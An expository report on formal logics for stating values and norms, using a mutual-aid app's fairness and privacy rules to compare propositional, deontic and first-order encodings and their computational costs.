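# Choosing a logic for stating values and norms: propositional, first-order, deontic and modal languages

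## Value properties and what a logic has to supply

A logic for values and norms is a formal language for stating what someone ought to do, or what would be good, precisely enough for a computer to check it. Philosophers built the first such languages to study moral and legal reasoning, and computer scientists now use them in software that has to follow rules or weigh values. The languages differ in what they can express. Propositional logic joins whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then". First-order logic adds individual people and things, along with "all" and "some". Modal logic adds operators that qualify a statement, for example as necessary, always true or known by someone. Deontic logic, which most logicians build as a kind of modal logic, has operators for obligation and permission.

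Anyone who wants a program to respect a value such as fairness has to choose one of these languages or a similar one, because a program can only check fairness in the form someone has written down.

### From "fairness" to a property a program can check

Osman and d'Inverno (2024) set out a general method for writing down values in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*. They point out that earlier work in AI mostly represented a value by a bare label or a goal. They use a graph instead, with abstract concepts at the top, more specific concepts below them, and, at the bottom, properties that a machine can verify.

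The running example is uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks, such as someone to cover a shift or lend chairs for a party. The first community to use it consisted of single mothers. For them, fairness meant balanced give and take, and they wanted to stop members from asking for help without ever offering any. A second community supported older people. Balanced give and take went against its values, since the older members were supposed to ask freely without volunteering in return. Fairness there meant that the volunteers shared the work evenly. Fairness therefore needed two different properties, and the graph can represent both.

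Formally, a value taxonomy is a triple $V = (N, E, I)$, where

- $N$ is a set of nodes, each of them either a label (such as "fairness" or "reciprocity") or a property that a machine can verify automatically in different states of the world;
- $E$ is a set of arrows from more general nodes to more specific ones, without cycles, though a node may have several parents ("equal treatment" falls under both "social justice" and "equality");
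- $I$ assigns each node an importance, or leaves it undefined.

Osman and d'Inverno call the checkable statements value properties. Each one specifies what honouring a value means in a given setting and can appear only at the bottom of the graph. They rate importance from −1 (complete opposition to the value) to 1, and a parent's importance must be an average of its children's. A community adapts the general graph by resetting these numbers. The older people's community assigns the give-and-take properties an importance of 0 and the even division of work 0.9.

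The graph then yields a score for behaviour. Let $e$ be whoever is acting, whether a person, a program or a whole community. The degree of satisfaction $sd(e,p)$ is a number for how far the behaviour of $e$ fulfils the value property $p$. The alignment score combines these numbers, weighted by importance, over the $n$ value properties in the taxonomy for the context $c$:

$$A(e,V_c) = \frac{\sum_p I_c(p)\cdot sd(e,p)}{n}$$

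In the worked example, a mutual-aid community offers incentives to volunteer and has rules for spreading tasks. The incentives produce 0.5 for balanced give and take, and the rules produce 0.9 for the even division of work. These two properties have importance 1 and 0.5 respectively, so the score is $(1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9)/2 = 0.475$.

Osman and d'Inverno call this a weighted average, but they divide by the number of properties, whereas a weighted average normally divides by the sum of the weights. A community that satisfied both properties perfectly would therefore score $1.5/2 = 0.75$, so 0.475 is much closer to the maximum than it looks. The single mothers' graph also contains a third property, to which they give importance 0. By the definition of a context's taxonomy, this property stays in the graph, and counting it would lower the score to about 0.32. The example leaves it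 out, although Osman and d'Inverno present removing such nodes as an optional step to make the picture easier to read. Dividing by the sum of the importances would fix both problems, at least where all the importances are positive. The example would then score about 0.63.

Osman and d'Inverno leave the choice of language for value properties to whoever implements the framework, which, they write, "can encompass any theory written in propositional, first-order, deontic or modal logic". *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024), a longer account of the same framework, extends the list to "other logics" and adds the condition that the satisfaction of a property "must be computationally verifiable". Their own examples use simple propositions for readability, but they grant that the language's expressive power matters when a property concerns an action itself, such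 as whether it is permitted, and not just its outcome. Whether the framework can be as neutral as they hope depends on what each logic can do.

### A precise property that rewards the wrong members

The simple examples already contain a warning. In prose, Osman and d'Inverno describe the fairness of the mutual-aid community as "one does not ask for help more than what they volunteer". In symbols, they define the matching value property as

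$$\frac{\#\text{requests}}{\#\text{offers}} > 1$$

This is true of exactly those members who ask for help more often than they offer it. The function for the degree of satisfaction runs the same way. With $R$ for the ratio of requests to offers, and $R_{\max}$ for the largest value that the designer allows, it is

$$sd(e,p_1) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{R-1}{R_{\max}-1} & \text{if } R > 1 \\[2ex] R-1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

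Four invented members show what happens, with $R_{\max}$ set to 5.

| Member | Requests | Offers | $R$ | Printed property | Printed degree | Rule in prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 2 | 5 | true | 1 | broken |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 1 | false | 0 | kept |
| Carla | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | false | −0.8 | kept |
| Dev | 6 | 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined | broken |

Ana gets the maximum fairness score, and Carla, who gives five times as much as she takes, gets close to the minimum. Dev is the member the single mothers were worried about, and the formula is undefined for him because it divides by zero.

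The reversal must be a slip. When Osman and d'Inverno define value taxonomies, their example of a value property has offers exceeding requests. They also describe a variant that counts only the occasions on which a member was chosen to help. In their story, some members volunteer but are never picked, and the system then stops them from asking for help. This makes sense only if a low count of help given counts against a member. Yet the same inequality appears in both accounts of the framework, and the longer one includes the scaling, which maps a ratio of 0 to −1 and the maximum ratio to 1.

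The slip affects the alignment score. With $R_{\max} = 5$, the 0.5 in the worked example corresponds to three requests for every offer. If the incentives led people to volunteer more, $R$ would fall, and so would the community's fairness score.

Reversing the inequality only partly repairs the property. The condition $R < 1$ would fail Ben, who is exactly in balance and so keeps the rule as the prose states it, and it would still not cover Dev. The condition #requests ≤ #offers handles all four members and avoids the division. It may still be wrong, because Osman and d'Inverno also describe the property as requests being *proportionate* to offers, and on that reading Carla is out of balance too, since she offers more than she requests. Writing a formula requires choosing between these readings, which the English leaves open. That requirement is much of what makes a formula useful, but it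 does not ensure that the choice is right. The printed property, for example, has one exact meaning that a program can compute in microseconds, but that meaning is the opposite of what the community wanted.

To find this error, someone has to compare the formula's results with cases that people have already judged, because nothing in the formula itself could reveal it. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) describes a project with the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona that builds this comparison into the method. For a collection of patient cases, doctors mark whether an action promotes, demotes or does not affect each of four bioethical values (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice). An evolutionary algorithm then searches for the formulas that best fit their answers. Checking against many such cases would expose a reversed inequality, but might miss a subtler error if no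 case in the collection happened to reveal it.

### What a logic consists of

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000), a logic typically consists of a language together with a deductive system, a semantics, or both. A small example from the mutual-aid community shows these parts.

The *language* is a set of symbols with strict rules for combining them. Let *shared* stand for "someone passed on Ana's address" and *consent* for "Ana agreed to it". The usual connectives are ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if ... then), so that *shared* → *consent* reads "if someone passed on Ana's address, Ana agreed to it". Brackets are part of the language, and they do real work. Suppose a committee decides that a helper may pass on an address if "the member has consented and the recipient belongs to the community or there is an emergency". That sentence has two readings:

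- (*consent* ∧ *insider*) ∨ *emergency*
- *consent* ∧ (*insider* ∨ *emergency*)

When Ana is unconscious and an ambulance crew needs her address, the first condition holds but the second fails. No sentence in a formal language is ambiguous between the two conditions.

In logic, a *model* is a mathematical description of a situation in which formulas are true or false. For propositional logic, a model is a list of which basic statements are true, so two basic statements, such as *shared* and *consent*, allow four models. The truth of a longer formula in a model follows step by step from the truth of its parts. For example, *shared* → *consent* is false in the model where *shared* is true and *consent* is false, and true in the other three. Much of the difference between logics is in what their models contain. Richer logics need richer models, with a population of individuals, a sequence of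 moments, or a set of alternative situations.

One or more premises *entail* a formula when every model that makes all the premises true also makes the formula true. This makes precise the everyday idea of one thing following from another, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* explains in terms of what must be true if the premises were. The premises *shared* → *consent* and ¬*consent* entail ¬*shared*, because only one of the four models makes both premises true, and in that model nobody has passed on the address. The premises *shared* → *consent* and *consent* do not entail *shared*, since Ana may have agreed without anyone passing on the address.

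A *deductive system* is a set of rules for deriving formulas from other formulas without referring to the models. In classical first-order logic, a conclusion is derivable from some premises exactly when the premises entail it.

Designers can use entailment to audit a value property before a program uses it. They list a few situations with the verdict each should receive, then check whether the property and the facts together entail that verdict. The printed fairness property, plus the fact that Ana asked ten times and offered twice, entails that Ana satisfies the property, so one such test would have caught the error.

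In ordinary logics of this kind, a formula is either true or false. The degree to which a property is satisfied has to be defined outside the logic, which is why Osman and d'Inverno need one definition for the fairness property and another for the function that measures how well it is satisfied.

### What a language can state, and what it costs to find out

A language's expressiveness depends on which differences between situations it can state. If *shared* and *consent* are the only basic statements, a situation in which Ben leaked the address and one in which Carla did are the same model, so every formula has the same truth value in both. To distinguish them, the designer has to add basic statements or move to a language that can name people.

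In *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) look back on three decades of checking hardware and software against logical specifications, a field they founded. Emerson argues there that expressiveness may matter even more than efficiency, since a method is pointless if its language cannot state the properties that people need. He distinguishes expressiveness from succinctness and convenience. Succinctness is how short a formula can be. Two languages may be able to state the same property, but one may need an exponentially longer formula. Convenience is how naturally people can write the property down. Nobody has a mathematical measure for it, but companies have spent many person-years designing languages that engineers find convenient. Convenience has some importance for stating values, because a community can hardly approve a formula that none of its members can read.

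Emerson notes that a more expressive logic is likely to be less efficient. Some logics are also undecidable, meaning that no procedure can always settle, in finite time, whether one formula entails another. Propositional logic is decidable because one can check every model, although the number of models doubles with each basic statement and passes a billion at thirty statements. First-order logic is undecidable. A search for a proof will succeed if there is one, but it may run forever if there is none.

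How much this matters depends on whether we are asking if a formula is true in one given model or if it follows from other formulas, which involves all models. When model checking, which answers the first question, appeared in the early 1980s, logicians who worked on programs were studying satisfiability, which is whether a formula has any model at all. They did not find truth in a single given model an interesting problem, and Emerson recalls that somebody called the new approach "disorienting". It was attractive because it could be fast. For one widely used temporal logic, the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. The model can still be enormous, because the number of combined states can be as large as the product of the numbers of states in its components. Ten components with ten states each can have ten billion combined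 states.

In the mutual-aid app, checking might mean going through last month's records and finding that nobody passed on an address without consent. This would show that the property was true in that model, but not that the app's rules prevent such a leak. To prove that, one must show that the rules entail the property, or build a model that contains everything the app could do and check the property there.

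Computing the alignment score requires only checking, in which the program evaluates each value property on a supplied description of the behaviour of $e$. Other questions a community might want to answer require entailment, such as whether a new rule adds anything to the old ones, or whether anyone can obey all of them together (they cannot if the rules entail a contradiction). Osman and d'Inverno write that one property could sit beneath another in the graph if the more general property subsumed the more specific one, but that this would require a mechanism to check subsumption. Checking subsumption means testing entailment, which the framework avoids by keeping value properties at the bottom of the graph.

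### Values and norms

So far this report has used "value" loosely, for everything that the community cares about, and the literature often does the same. Morgan and Wyner, in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, reviewed 57 articles and found that many use the word without explicitly defining it. Authors who do define it generally agree that values are "abstract principles that guide behaviour". Norms are different from values. De Giorgis, Gangemi and Damiano (2022), in *Basic Human Values and Moral Foundations Theory in ValueNet Ontology*, quote a relevant contrast from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen: the theory of obligation is about what people ought to do because their position and past commitments require it, while the theory of value is about what ought to be so because it would be good, or at least better than the alternative.

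A value concerns what is good, and a norm concerns what is required. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, add that norms express what the members of a group expect of each other, and that a member can deviate from a norm and try to justify doing so. A norm can also stop serving the value behind it, as in their example of a vaccination requirement that remains in force after the pandemic has ended. They also observe that researchers typically write norms in deontic logic or as rules but leave values implicit, as preferences inferred from behaviour, and that no framework yet unites values and norms.

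Osman relates norms and values through states of the world. Norms change which states a community will reach, and values are equations for assessing those states. For example, if uHelp has a norm that blocks new requests from anyone whose requests already exceed their offers, the community can judge that norm by the resulting balance of give and take. In practice, legislators may have ethics in mind when they make norms but only sometimes consider moral values explicitly, as Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2024) remark in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*.

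A language for norms has to distinguish norms from descriptions of what people do, because a norm stays in force when someone violates it. If Ben passes on Ana's address without consent, the statement "nobody passes on addresses without consent" becomes false, but his act is a violation because the norm "nobody *may* pass on addresses without consent" is still in force. A language for values can perhaps do without this distinction, as long as every value property describes how things are. But Osman and d'Inverno want value properties to cover the permissibility of actions as well, as in "lying is never acceptable", which brings norms into the framework.

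### Four test norms

We test each logic on four norms of a mutual-aid community. The first is Osman and d'Inverno's fairness rule, stated the right way round. We invented the other three for illustration.

1. No member asks for help more often than they offer it.
2. Nobody may pass on a member's address without that member's consent.
3. Whoever has done so must tell the member within a day.
4. In a medical emergency, anyone may pass on the address.

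Norm 1 covers every member and compares two counts, so a language needs a way to express statements about all persons and about quantities. The norm also doesn't specify when it must hold. If it must hold at every moment, a newcomer's first request breaks it unless an offer came earlier. Dev can take help for eleven months before anyone can object if it must hold only at the end of the year.

For Norm 2, the logic must be able to describe a situation in which the prohibition holds and someone has violated it. This is the difficulty described above, and it arises even though Norm 2 looks like the easiest of the four.

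Norm 3 takes effect when someone breaks norm 2. Suppose Ben gives Ana's address to a salesman on Monday at noon. He has broken norm 2, and he now has until noon on Tuesday to tell her. Telling her by then satisfies norm 3 but does not undo the breach of norm 2. Logicians call a duty that arises because someone has violated another duty a contrary-to-duty obligation, and norm 3 is one with a deadline.

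If Ben gives Ana's address to an ambulance crew while she is unconscious, norm 4 permits what norm 2, taken literally, forbids. Readers see that the emergency is an exception, but norm 2 does not mention one, and a logic in which rules hold without exception will derive that Ben's act was both forbidden and permitted. The wording also leaves open whether Ben owes Ana a message the next day. Taken literally, norm 3 requires one because he passed on her address without consent. But if the purpose of norm 3 is to repair a wrong, he owes her nothing, because he did no wrong.

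## Propositional logic: norms as combinations of fixed facts

Propositional logic is the simplest language on Osman and d'Inverno's list, and reasoning with it takes the least computation. Its smallest units, called atoms, are whole statements such as "Ben passed on Ana's address". Atoms have no internal structure, so the logic has no way to connect this statement with "Ben passed on Carla's address", although both are about Ben.

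A model makes each atom true or false, and four rules then fix the truth value of every longer formula:

- ¬φ is true when φ is false.
- φ ∧ ψ is true when both parts are true.
- φ ∨ ψ is true when at least one part is true.
- φ → ψ is true except when φ is true and ψ is false.

Entailment is decidable because a program can check every model. A program that tests satisfiability can also decide entailment, because premises entail a conclusion exactly when no model satisfies both the premises and the conclusion's negation.

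Satisfiability is NP-complete. It is in NP because a computer can quickly check a proposed model by applying the four rules. It is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, because Cook showed in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971) that every problem in NP reduces to asking whether some propositional formula is true in all models. Known algorithms can take exponential time in the worst case, but modern solvers often handle formulas with very many atoms quickly because they rule out large groups of models at once.

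### One atom for every pair of members

To write norm 2 in this language, let $s_{ij}$ stand for "$i$ passes on $j$'s address" and $c_{ij}$ for "$j$ has consented to $i$ doing so". The norm becomes a conjunction with one part, $s_{ij} \rightarrow c_{ij}$, for each ordered pair of members. A community of 100 members has 100 × 99 = 9,900 such pairs, so it needs 9,900 atoms for the sharing alone. Ana may be happy for Ben to give her address to Carla but not to Dev. To express this, each atom must also name a third member as the recipient, which raises the number to 970,200. Norm 3 has a deadline, so it needs atoms that mention times.

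| What the atom states | 100 members | 101 members | 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i$ passes on $j$'s address | 9,900 | 10,100 | 999,000 |
| $i$ passes on $j$'s address to $k$ | 970,200 | 999,900 | 997,002,000 |
| $i$ passes on $j$'s address in a given hour of a 30-day month | 7,128,000 | 7,272,000 | 719,280,000 |

The second column shows that the formula, whatever its size, doesn't cover new members. When someone joins, 200 conjuncts and 400 atoms have to be added, with 200 of the atoms for sharing and 200 for consent. The community adopted one rule about everybody, but propositional logic can only state the rule's consequences for a fixed list of people.

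In practice, programmers don't write these formulas by hand. They write rules with variables, and a program called a grounder generates the propositional versions. Answer set programming, a family of rule languages for search problems, usually works this way. A rule with variables can be seen as an abbreviation for a group of propositional rules (*EZSMT Version 3, Matured*, 2026). Before any simplification, a rule with $k$ variables and $n$ named objects has $n^k$ instances. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (*Diminution*, 2025) remark that a planner of this kind for household robots would mostly fail with only a few hundred objects, because grounding takes too long. They save time by grounding over a well-chosen subset of the objects.

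Semmelrock and Friedrich (2026), in *Investigating the Grounding Bottleneck for a Large-Scale Configuration Problem*, measured how generating every instance of each rule limits the size of problem that can be solved. They used a task devised by Siemens, in which a program must put people's things into cabinets and the cabinets into rooms without exceeding capacities or mixing owners. With an hour and 32 GB of memory, the standard tools handled at most 400 things. A system that generates instances only when the solver needs them reached about 2,100, but real configuration problems can have 30,000 components. Under one of the rules, a thing can't go in a higher-numbered cabinet than any thing numbered above it. This rule has four variables, two for things and two for cabinets, so with 400 things and 80 cabinets it has about 252 million instances.

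The mutual-aid community is in a better position. To check last month's records, a program can go through the disclosures that happened and ignore the hundreds of thousands of false atoms. Even questions of entailment may be easy, since the number of atoms is a poor guide to how hard a formula is. For instance, any model in which nobody passes on anything satisfies Norm 2. The number of atoms becomes a serious obstacle when the community is large and its rules link three or four people at a time.

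### Counting inside an atom

Norm 1 compares how often a member asks for help with how often they offer it. Expressing this ratio requires numbers and division, which propositional logic lacks, although Osman and d'Inverno describe the examples in their framework as "simple propositions". The only way to read their property as a simple proposition is to treat the whole comparison as one atom, *balanced*, whose truth value a separate program computes from the counts.

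This is enough to compute an alignment score, but it prevents the audit described in the previous section. "Ana asked ten times", "Ana offered twice" and *balanced* are unrelated atoms, so the first two entail nothing about the third. A reversed inequality would be in the counting program, where no entailment test could detect it.

A designer who fixes a maximum number of events in advance can bring the counting inside the logic. *Encoding Linear Constraints into SAT* (2020) describes a method by Bailleux and Boufkhad for doing so. Give each possible event an atom, such as "request 7 took place". Split the list of atoms in half and repeat the procedure on each half, which yields atoms $w_j$ for "at least $j$ in the first half are true" and $w'_k$ for "at least $k$ in the second half are true". Then combine them:

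$$z_i = \bigvee_{j+k=i} (w_j \wedge w'_k)$$

where $w_0$ and $w'_0$ are always true. The new atom $z_i$ is true exactly when at least $i$ of the events took place, so adding $\neg z_3$ limits them to two. For $n$ events, the method needs on the order of $n \log n$ atoms and $n^2$ clauses. With one such counter for Ana's requests and another for her offers, norm 1 requires that whenever the first reaches a number, the second does too. The result is correct, but no member of the community could read it.

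Other value frameworks also leave the content of their propositions unexamined. In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024), an agent gives each value a weight and rates every proposition against each value. The agent accepts a proposition if none of the proposition's ratings falls below the weight of the corresponding value. For example, someone who cares a lot about taste rejects a mediocre coffee that a less demanding drinker would accept. Wyner and colleagues are neutral about whether the propositions are atomic, complex or "simply strings".

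Strings have no logical relations, so the designer has to list by hand which pairs of propositions cannot be true together. A list of pairs can miss conflicts among three or more propositions. For example, "Ben or Carla leaked the address", "Ben did not leak it" and "Carla did not leak it" are compatible two at a time but contradictory as a set. If they are written as complex propositions, a propositional solver finds the contradiction, while the framework's test for consistent states would accept all three together.

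### Obligations as extra atoms

So far, the encoding of norm 2 only describes what people do. If Ben leaks Ana's address, one conjunct becomes false, but nothing in the model represents the fact that this was prohibited. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, fix this with almost no extra computation, and their result is the best argument for staying with propositional logic.

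They start from an older logic by Brian Chellas in which $O\varphi$ means that φ is obligatory and $F\varphi$ that φ is forbidden, for any formula φ. They then allow these operators to apply only to an atom or to another obligation or prohibition. They take this idea partly from the Mīmāṃsā school of Sanskrit philosophy, which understood each command as having a single goal. $Fs$ ("sharing is forbidden") is allowed, and so is $OFs$ ("it is obligatory that sharing be forbidden"), but $O(p \wedge q)$ must be written as $Op \wedge Oq$.

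With this restriction, a solver can treat $Fs$ as an atom separate from $s$. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that reasoning in the fragment is the same as ordinary propositional reasoning. They build a model of Chellas's logic with one world for each assignment of truth values to the ordinary and normative atoms, and show that each normative atom is true in exactly the worlds whose assignment makes it true. Every combination of truth values is therefore possible.

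The formula $Fs \wedge s$ now has a model in which sharing is forbidden and Ben shares anyway, which is the situation norm 2 requires. The formula $Os \wedge Fs$ also has a model, so the logic can describe an agent facing a dilemma without contradiction.

Most norms have conditions, and the obvious way to write them is with an arrow: ¬*c* → *Fs*, "if Ana has not consented, sharing is forbidden". But an arrow is true whenever its first part is false. If Ana has consented, ¬*c* → *Fs* is true, and so is ¬*c* → *Os*, whether or not the community ever adopted either norm. Engesser and Ciabattoni therefore add explicit conditional norms, $\mathbf{O}(q \mid p)$ and $\mathbf{F}(q \mid p)$, which the designer lists as part of the system. Each comes with a detachment rule:

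$$\mathbf{F}(q \mid p) \wedge p \rightarrow Fq$$

$\mathbf{F}(s \mid \neg c)$ and the fact that Ana has not consented together imply that sharing is forbidden. The rule for obligations has the same form. A program can decide whether a formula in this language is satisfiable by adding the detachment rule for every conditional norm in the formula and passing everything to an ordinary solver. This adds little to the size of the problem, so satisfiability remains NP-complete, as in plain propositional logic.

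Detachment has no exceptions. If Ana is unconscious and an ambulance crew needs her address, she has still not consented, and $Fs$ still follows. Norm 4 would have to add $\neg Fs$, which contradicts $Fs$. The designer can write the exception into the condition, as $\mathbf{F}(s \mid \neg c \wedge \neg \mathit{emergency})$, but then has to foresee every exception.

The restriction also makes it impossible to express an obligation to do one of two things. Suppose Dev borrowed chairs and must either return them or pay for them. $O(\mathit{return} \vee \mathit{pay})$ is not a formula of the fragment, and $O\mathit{return} \vee O\mathit{pay}$ means instead that one particular option is obligatory. Engesser and Ciabattoni see this as partly a benefit, because it blocks Ross's paradox, the inference from a duty to post a letter to a duty to post it or burn it.

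As a workaround, the designer can add an atom *settle*, state that it is true exactly when Dev returns the chairs or pays, and make *settle* obligatory. A program will then detect a violation correctly. However, it cannot derive from $O\mathit{settle}$ and $F\mathit{pay}$ that Dev ought to return the chairs, because the logic does not apply the definition of *settle* inside an obligation.

### Choosing the least bad action

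Engesser and Ciabattoni want an agent to act on these norms even when it cannot obey all of them. They give each norm a positive weight and look for the decision whose violated norms have the lowest total weight. A conditional obligation is violated when its condition holds and what it requires is false.

Suppose norm 2 has weight 3 and norm 3, the duty to tell Ana afterwards, has weight 1. Without Ana's consent, Ben's penalty is 0 if he keeps the address to himself, 3 if he shares it and tells her, and 4 if he shares it and doesn't tell her. Once he has shared it, telling her gives the lower penalty, whatever positive weights the two norms have. This encoding omits the deadline, but it correctly represents the duty that follows the violation.

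Norm 4 fits less well. Engesser and Ciabattoni suggest giving more specific norms higher weights so that they override general ones. That works for duties, but norm 4 is a permission, and nobody can violate a permission. To use weights here, the designer would have to turn the permission to pass on the address in an emergency into a duty to do so.

Weights also add up, so several minor norms can outweigh a major one. If ten norms are to be ranked in strict priority, each weight must exceed the sum of all the lower ones, as in 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512.

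An agent often doesn't know which conditions hold, so Engesser and Ciabattoni add an operator $B_a$ for "agent $a$ believes that". An agent's beliefs must be consistent, and the agent knows what it does and does not believe. In their example, a self-driving car should move right to let an emergency vehicle pass (weight 1) but must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2). The car believes that an emergency vehicle is coming but has no belief either way about a cyclist. It assumes the worst about anything its beliefs leave open, so it stays put and violates the norm with weight 1 rather than risk violating the norm with weight 2. If there is no cyclist, moving right would have violated neither norm.

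Beliefs take the full language beyond propositional logic, since evaluating them requires a set of alternative situations. Engesser and Ciabattoni conjecture that satisfiability becomes PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists generally take to be harder than NP-complete. Finding the best decision, however, reduces to a propositional problem under two conditions:

- *Decision-soundness:* the agent has at least one possible decision, and each possible decision is consistent with the facts, norms and beliefs in the description.
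- *Locality:* the agent controls each norm and whatever it requires or forbids, or has a definite belief about them, and the conditions of norms refer only to the agent's own beliefs.

The problem then becomes weighted partial MaxSAT, for which efficient solvers exist. Such a solver must satisfy every hard constraint, and it minimises the total weight of the soft constraints it breaks. For each norm $n$, the translation adds an atom $z_n$, a hard constraint that $z_n$ is true exactly when the agent violates $n$, and a soft constraint $\neg z_n$ with the weight of the norm. The translation takes polynomial time. If the agent's beliefs about everything outside its control are also correct, the decision that looks best to the agent is the best one given the actual facts.

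That last guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Engesser and Ciabattoni rewrite the norms to make the car example local. The car must now move right if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and it can rule out a cyclist, and it must not move right if it cannot rule one out. If there is no cyclist but the car is unsure, staying put is now the best decision from both points of view. The two perspectives agree because the new norms no longer require what the old ones did, and the ambulance is still stuck behind the car.

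The same method could be used with Osman and d'Inverno's alignment score. If every value property is a norm that is either satisfied or violated, and its weight is its importance, which must be positive, the decision with the lowest total weight of violations also has the highest score. How well this scales is unknown because Engesser and Ciabattoni leave implementing and testing the translation to future work. This use would also need the thousands of atoms for norm 2, and more for prohibitions and beliefs.

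### A dilemma that resisted translation

Jeromela (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework*, a bachelor's thesis at TU Wien, finding that propositional logic is not expressive enough to represent a moral dilemma satisfactorily. The thesis is about argumentation frameworks, which are graphs whose nodes are arguments and whose arrows show which argument attacks which. In one variant, each argument promotes a value, and an attack fails if the target's value ranks higher than the attacker's. In another, called "semi-abstract", each argument has a propositional formula as its claim, so a program can derive further attacks. For example, an argument against "p or q" is also an argument against p. Jeromela combined the two variants and wanted to try the combination on a case.

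In the dilemma, a self-driving car is in a tunnel when a drunk driver swerves into its lane. If the car continues straight, its passenger and the drunk driver die. If it turns left, it kills a motorcyclist and saves the other two. Jeromela wrote seven arguments, some consequentialist and some deontological (based on whether an act is right in itself). The arguments gave sensible results as plain nodes in a graph with values. "The car should never take an action that kills someone" was acceptable if deontology ranked higher, and "the car should change lanes if fewer people die" was acceptable if consequentialism ranked higher.

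The trouble began when Jeromela translated the claims into formulas with nine atoms, including *stay*, *switch*, *murder*, *fewer* and *kill*. These two arguments became

- (*stay* → ¬*murder*) ∧ (*switch* → *murder*)
- (*switch* → *fewer*) ∧ (*stay* → ¬*fewer*)

They attack each other in the graph, but the formulas are compatible, because both are true if the car switches lanes, commits murder and kills fewer people. The disagreement was about what the car *should* do, but the translation kept only the predicted consequences.

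Another pair came out worse. "Switching lanes lets the drunk driver endanger others" became *switch* → *endanger*, and the reply, that a possible harm is better than a certain extra death, became simply *endanger*. The reply now entails the claim it is meant to rebut. By the framework's general attack principle, an attack on a claim extends to any claim that entails it, so the reply would attack itself. (The weaker set of principles that Jeromela uses in a worked example avoids this result.)

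Jeromela gives four reasons for the failure. The logic has no operator for "should" and no quantifiers, the atom *kill* means different things in different arguments, and the formulas differ so much from the original sentences that the attacks between them may no longer be justified.

More atoms would have solved part of this. Separate atoms for killing and letting die remove the ambiguity in *kill*. With only three people at risk, three atoms can state who dies, and "fewer people die" can be spelled out case by case. Engesser and Ciabattoni's normative atoms supply the missing "should", so the deontologist can assert the prohibition *F switch* and the consequentialist the obligation *O switch*. If the prohibition has weight 3 and the obligation weight 2, the car stays in its lane, and if the weights are swapped, it turns. Propositional logic can therefore represent the dilemma well enough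 to choose an action, even though one translation failed.

The debate itself is harder to express in propositional logic. "Never take an action that kills someone" is a principle about all actions and all people, but atoms about this tunnel can only record what the principle implies in this case. Someone would also have to compare a possible harm with a certain death beforehand and enter the result as a fact or a weight. Jeromela considered the extreme case of one atom per argument and rejected it, because no new attacks could then be derived and the formulas would add nothing to the plain graph. Finer atoms avoid this problem only if someone also writes the formulas that connect them, and each formula settles in advance part of the argument that the framework was supposed to work out.

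## First-order logic: persons, quantities and universal rules

First-order logic can state "never take an action that kills someone" for all actions and all people at once, because it divides the atoms of propositional logic into parts:

- *Constants*, such as *ana* and *ben*, name individuals.
- *Predicates* stand for properties and relations. *Member*(*ana*) means that Ana is a member, and *Shares*(*ben*, *ana*) that Ben passes on Ana's address.
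- *Variables*, such as $x$ and $y$, hold the place of individuals, and *quantifiers* tell us how many individuals we are talking about: $\forall x$ means "for every $x$" and $\exists x$ means "for at least one $x$".
- The *identity* sign, $=$, means that two terms refer to the same individual.

"Ben passed on Ana's address" and "Ben passed on Carla's address" now visibly have something in common, since both contain *Shares* and *ben*.

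A model consists of a collection of individuals, called the universe, and an interpretation that specifies which individual each constant names and which individuals each predicate is true of. The connectives work as they do in propositional logic. As Westerståhl explains in *Quantifiers*, $\forall x\,\varphi$ is true in a model when $\varphi$ is true of every individual in the universe, and $\exists x\,\varphi$ is true when $\varphi$ is true of at least one.

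Norm 2 then takes one line:

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\big((\mathit{Member}(y) \wedge x \neq y \wedge \mathit{Shares}(x,y)) \rightarrow \mathit{Consents}(y,x)\big)$$

Here *Consents*(*y*, *x*) means that $y$ has agreed to $x$ passing on the address, and $x \neq y$ lets members give out their own address. Unlike the propositional version, this formula doesn't need editing when someone joins, because the new member is simply added to the model as another individual.

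The formula still only describes what people do. A designer can represent the prohibition itself by adding a separate predicate, *Forbidden*(*x*, *y*), for "$x$ is forbidden to pass on $y$'s address", following the idea behind Engesser and Ciabattoni's normative atoms. The norm then makes *Forbidden*(*x*, *y*) true whenever $y$ is another member who has not consented, whether or not $x$ passes on the address.

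To state norm 3, we need to include times among the individuals. If $x$ passes on $y$'s address at time $t$ without consent, there must be a time $u$, at most 24 hours after $t$, at which $x$ tells $y$. Because the same $y$ appears in both halves of the rule, if Ben passes on Ana's address without consent, he has to tell Ana, and telling Carla does not count.

### Principles for everyone relevantly alike

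Many philosophers think that moral principles have to be universal. R. M. Hare, who taught at Oxford for most of his career, argued that someone who judges that one person ought to do something must judge the same of anyone in a relevantly similar situation. He called this feature of moral judgments universalizability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* retells his best-known example, which is easy to follow with our own characters. Ana owes money to Ben, Ben owes money to Carla, and the law lets creditors jail their debtors. If Ben simply decides to have Ana jailed, there may be nothing to say to him. But if he judges that he *ought* to, he commits himself to a principle such as

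$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\big((\mathit{Owes}(x,y) \wedge \mathit{OnlyWay}(y,x)) \rightarrow \mathit{OughtToJail}(y,x)\big)$$

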